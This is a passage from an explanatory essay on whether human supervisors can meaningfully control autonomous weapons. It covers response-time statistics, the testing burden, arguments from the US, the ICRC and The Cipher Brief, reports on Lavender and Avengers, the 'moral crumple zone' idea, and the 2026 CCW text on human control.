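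Small failure rates also add up over many alerts. If 1 supervisor in 20 misses the time budget, each alert has a 95% chance of a timely response. For 20 independent alerts, the chance of at least one miss is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If takeovers meet the time requirement on 95% of alerts, a patrol with 20 alerts has about a 64% chance of at least one late takeover. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a late-takeover rate of about 1 in 390 alerts.

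The calculation assumes that each alert reaches a supervisor at random. If one supervisor is always slow and is on duty for all 20 alerts, she may miss every one while her colleagues miss none. Testers should therefore report results for each person as well as for the group. A few slow people may need more training or a different job, but if everyone is occasionally slow, the system needs to give supervisors more time or have a safer fallback state.

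Rare misses are also hard to rule out. If 20 supervisors each face one failure and all respond in time, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 takeovers without a miss, or 472 hours of testing if each eight-hour watch provides one clean takeover. Showing that it is below 1 in 390 would take about 1,170 watches, which few programmes could carry out.

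Testers can save some of this effort by measuring the steps separately. They can run the detector on thousands of hours of recorded patrols without a supervisor, and time the link and the boat's response repeatedly. Only noticing, rebuilding awareness, deciding and acting have to be tested on a person at the end of a long watch. But separate tests miss problems between steps, such as an alert that arrives on time but opens the wrong boat's view, so testers still need to run some complete takeovers.

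A useful report would give the median response time, the time within which 95% of supervisors responded, the slowest time and the number who never responded. If the report leaves out those who never responded, the average looks better as more people miss the alert, because only those who noticed it have a response time.

### When requirements conflict

Improving one row of the table can easily make another worse. More information helps the supervisor judge whether boat 3 is right, but it takes longer to read. A lower alarm threshold catches more failures but makes each alert less believable. Asking "Are you sure?" before a command takes effect prevents some mistaken commands but takes time. Designers can partly resolve this last conflict by basing the need for confirmation on how serious a mistake would be. An order to hold position can usually take effect at once because the supervisor can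 cancel it, but an order to fire should require confirmation.

The last row of the table, the share of complete takeovers that succeed, is the best way to settle most of these conflicts. A line about the tide that adds three seconds of reading belongs on the display if it saves eight seconds of searching, but should go on another page if it changes nobody's decision. The answer may differ between boat 1 and boat 3, so a designer who wants one layout for every alert has to test it on both.

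Sometimes no interface will meet the requirement. With the step times in the earlier example, the supervisor needs 42 seconds for an informed veto, but boat 3's veto window is 20 seconds. Better displays might save ten seconds, but probably not the 22 needed. The remaining choices are to give her fewer boats so that she loses less awareness, to require her consent, or to lengthen the window. A 60-second window would be long enough, but a contact approaching at 30 knots would come about 600 metres closer before the boat moved.

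## Whether supervision by exception gives a human real control

Boat 3's supervisor has a working veto button and the authority to press it, but she needs 42 seconds to work out whether she should and has only 20 seconds to do so. Diplomats, lawyers and soldiers disagree about whether that counts as control. They have usually called the question "meaningful human control" since 2013, when the British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase.

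### The case for supervision

The United States is the most influential defender of the view that supervision can be enough. *Human Responsibility Retained* (Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, Lieber Institute, 2026) traces the US position to Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American delegates argue that no single threshold can suit every weapon. A system shooting down drones during a heavy attack may need less human input than a drone that circles over a city looking for a target (a loitering munition).

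They also argue that the law of war already requires human judgment where it matters, such as in telling combatants from civilians, and that a fixed standard would put forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore it. In March 2026 they rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

On this view, the supervisor's veto is the last of several human checks. Before boat 3 left harbour, lawyers had reviewed it, testers had tried to make it fail and a commander had chosen its patrol line. The supervisor doesn't have to catch every mistake, and a good interface, realistic training and a safe fallback state make her more likely to catch some. The experiments on lists of changes and on rehearsing failures give this some support.

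But "appropriate" sets no minimum. The Patriot crews of 2003 had full authority to intervene but, in Hawley's view, lacked the training to use it. If a test shows that supervisors need more time than they have, a government that relies on supervision has to say whether it will change the weapon or field it anyway.

### The case for limits set in advance

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argued in 2021 that automation had already made human control of some air defence systems close to meaningless. In their view, operators need to understand how the system picks targets, know what is happening around it and be able to question its choices. An operator with only seconds and a display produced by the same system can rarely do all three.

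If people can't control a weapon at the last moment, they have to control it earlier. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes rules for doing so in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The CCW is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that are indiscriminate or cause excessive injury. The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit, and those that target people. It would allow the rest to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks and warships.

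How long a commander's decision to attack stays correct depends on the kind of target. In the ICRC's example, a civilian bus carrying soldiers may be a lawful target, but it becomes a civilian object again once they get off, so someone has to check its status just before the attack. A warship remains a warship, so a decision made hours earlier is much more likely to still be correct. A soldier's status can change in a second if the soldier surrenders or is wounded, which is one reason the ICRC wants to exclude people as targets altogether.

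Limits on the type of target still depend on the software recognising that type. An anti-radiation missile is a military objective by nature, but the Patriot computer in Kuwait classified a Tornado jet as one. Limits on area, time and number of engagements are more reliable because they don't depend on classification. If boat 3 had to wait for its supervisor after each interception, a classifier that mistook every pilot boat for a threat would cause only one bad interception before the supervisor checked. But a real attack by several boats would get past it.

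### The case against waiting

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that in some defensive tasks, waiting for a human leads to more deaths. Its main example is Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone designed to find and destroy incoming Russian drones without a human approving each interception. The article argues that in a mass attack, requiring approval for every interception can lead to more civilian and military casualties than letting the system act under rules that people set beforehand.

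Whether this is true depends on four numbers. Let e be the share of interceptions that would be mistakes, c the chance that the supervisor stops a mistake in time, and h the number of people a mistake kills. Let d be the number of extra deaths per interception that the wait causes, including deaths from threats that she wrongly stops the system from attacking. Waiting saves more lives than it costs only if:

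e × c × h > d

Suppose one interception in 1,000 would be a mistake that kills ten people, and the supervisor catches half of these. Waiting for the supervisor then saves an average of 0.005 lives per interception. If waiting also lets one more drone in 100 get through, and each of those kills one person on average, it loses 0.01 lives, twice as many as it saves. Near a busy airport, where a mistake could kill 150 people, waiting would save 0.075 lives, more than it would lose. Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in February 2022, so its interceptors are unlikely to meet an airliner. The case for Octopus is therefore stronger over Ukraine than over most countries.

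The research on lost awareness is relevant to c because, if supervisors can't understand the situation in time, c is close to zero and waiting causes deaths without preventing any. The article and the ICRC start from the same doubt about hurried supervisors, and their conclusions can be compatible. The ICRC's proposed limits would probably allow an interceptor that attacked only incoming drones, if it was predictable enough.

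Delay is a stronger argument against requiring an operator's consent than against having her supervise. An operator who can call off an interceptor already in flight causes no delay, but she would still need to know when to do it.

The Cipher Brief also points to Ukraine's losses, including one brigade's report that it lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week. Such losses are a strong reason to move operators away from the front, but a weaker reason to hand their decisions to machines. In late 2025, Ukrainian ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days while people controlled them from safe locations.

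The Lieber Institute post *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* says the war has left the requirement that a human approve every lethal engagement "effectively dead", but holds that commanders are still responsible. The Cipher Brief's account is more cautious, reporting that full autonomy is still rare and that most systems have an operator who approves or supervises.

### How many targets people can review

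Ukraine's Avengers software searches video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief. People still check the targets and decide which ones to attack. The publication asks at what point tired analysts begin to approve recommendations they can't properly assess.

The weekly figure alone is not enough to tell whether the review is real. It averages one target every 50 seconds around the clock, which is far too many for one person. But if each check takes five minutes, 12,000 checks take 1,000 hours, or the working week of 25 people. At 20 seconds each, fewer than two people could do them all. One would also need to know the number of reviewers, how long they spend on each target, how many targets arrive at peak times and how often reviewers reject a wrong one. The Cipher Brief gives none of these, so the Avengers example shows how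 much there is to review but not how much people can review well.

Mako and Al-Thani describe reports from Gaza that operators spent only about twenty seconds on each target generated by Israel's Lavender system, which had a reported error rate of 10%. These figures come from anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to *+972 Magazine* in 2024, and the Israeli military disputed the magazine's account. If the figures are right, one in ten targets would have been wrong for a reviewer who approved everything.

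Lavender's operators worked by consent, so requiring approval does not guarantee control either. Unlike a ship's crew facing an incoming missile, they could have had more time for each target if whoever organised the work had approved fewer strikes or assigned more people.

### Who takes the blame

The cultural anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in the supervisor's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. An organisation gives a supervisor formal authority over a system but little real power to stop it. After a failure, investigators find that the supervisor could in theory have intervened, and they attribute the failure to her error. The design that made the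 error likely may then go unchanged.

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Other testimony at the hearing dealt with AI that shapes a decision while one person remains formally responsible for it.

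The accidents in the public record only partly fit Elish's argument. An Army board blamed the tactical director for the F/A-18 shootdown, and the Nogales findings ranked the pilot's error above the faulty consoles as a cause. But the British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown examined causes well beyond the crew's actions, and after the Gettysburg shootdown the Navy relieved the captain and also corrected the combat system.

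The American reply is that responsibility rests not only with the operator but also with commanders and the people who design or approve a weapon. This is a good answer to the charge of unfairness if inquiries act on it. Someone set boat 3's window at twenty seconds, and someone else gave one supervisor four boats. If they had seen a test in which supervisors were too slow, they knowingly accepted the risk, and a signed record of that decision would let an inquiry hold them responsible. Without that record, the designer can blame the specification, the commander can blame the test report, and the tester can blame the contract.

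Even a perfect record would not give the supervisor control, because using it to punish the right commander after the accident doesn't help her stop boat 3 during those twenty seconds.

### The 2026 Convention text

On 5 September 2026, the states party to the CCW agreed on a non-binding document about lethal autonomous weapons, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The document is the final report of a group of governmental experts. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The group's chair dated the agreement to Friday 4 September in a later session, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A United Nations transcript of the last day shows that he had proposed to "stop the clock" that Friday evening so that delegates could finish, which probably explains the earlier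 date.

The GGE on LAWS's December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes systems that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The chair explained before the adoption that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It would therefore seem to include a Patriot battery in automatic mode, even when a human supervises it.

Delegates disagreed over how to word the reference to human control. Earlier drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". In a statement to the group on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged states to put "human" before both nouns. In the UN's automatic transcripts, the chair and the delegate of Türkiye both use the phrase "control and human judgment". Read literally, this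 requires human judgment but leaves open who or what exercises the control, which would suit a government that had refused the term "human control" in March. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless describes the final text as affirming the need for "human control and judgment".

According to the organisation's statement, the draft gave this requirement four parts:

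- a responsible chain of command that lets a human assess whether an attack is lawful and ethical
- limits on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements
- an assurance that only a human can change the targets and the mission
- a way to deactivate the weapon.

The limits in the second part are similar to what the ICRC wants. The first part comes closest to addressing the supervisor's problem, but the summary mentions no test of whether the human has enough time to make the assessment.

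The chair reported that the final text still specifies how people exercise control and judgment, and that they must be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Human Rights Watch reports that states removed the references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, mainly at the insistence of Russia and the United States. Their removal is a setback for anyone who wants testable interfaces, because designers decide most of what a supervisor can see.

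States already read the result differently. Türkiye put on record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control. It also reads the text as permitting autonomous functions within limits that a human authorised earlier. On that reading, boat 3's interception could count as authorised even if its supervisor never saw the alert. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control. Austria regretted that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

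In November, the Convention's review conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The Convention works by consensus, so one country can block a treaty.

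### The trouble with "the loop"

In much of this debate, a human is "in the loop" if the system needs their approval to act, "on the loop" if it acts without approval but they can override it, and "out of the loop" if nobody supervises it. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the metaphor. The loop was once a real circuit, in which sensors sent signals to a controller and the controller sent instructions back to the machine. People now also say "in the loop" to mean kept informed. The out-of-the-loop problem is mainly about information, whereas "on the loop" is about authority, so boat 3's supervisor can be on the loop, able to override the boat, and still be out of the loop because they don't know enough about what it is doing.

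Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing" for mentioning a human to make a system look safer than the evidence warrants. They cite a survey of over a hundred studies in which people and AI together made worse decisions, on average, than the better of the two alone. This is a reason not to assume that a human improves every decision. But a veto exists mainly to stop rare and terrible mistakes, and a supervisor could prevent the worst mistakes while lowering average accuracy.

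Their complaint that decision systems contain no real loop fits patrol boats poorly, since the supervisor's commands do travel back to the boat. Their practical advice is more useful. They suggest asking what the supervisor can see, when she can intervene and whether intervening makes any difference. The term "on the loop" covers both a supervisor who has twenty seconds to intervene and one who has twenty minutes.

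### Questions of fact and of value

Experiments and records could settle part of the dispute.

| Question of fact | If yes | If no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can supervisors on a realistic watch understand and stop a wrong action within the time budget? | Supervision can give real control | Control has to come from earlier limits |
| Can the software recognise permitted targets, even when an enemy disguises them? | Limits on target type protect others | Only limits such as area, time and number are dependable |
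| Does waiting cost more lives than the supervisor's vetoes save? | Fewer people die if the system acts at once | A veto window is worth its delay |

The answers will differ between weapons. A ship with 31 seconds before a missile arrives almost certainly fails the first test, while a boat that can safely hold its position for seven minutes may pass it. Governments that disagree about supervised autonomy in general can each be right if they have different weapons in mind.

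Experiments could not settle other disagreements. The ICRC opposes weapons that target people largely because of the risk of unlawful killing, so its case would weaken if machines came to make fewer such mistakes than soldiers do. That result would not persuade someone who believes that a machine should never decide to kill a person. The calculation for Octopus counts every death equally, but a government may think it owes more to an airline passenger, who has accepted none of the risks of war, than to the soldiers its interceptors protect. People can also agree that a supervisor had no time to understand an attack and still disagree about whether she should have accepted the post.
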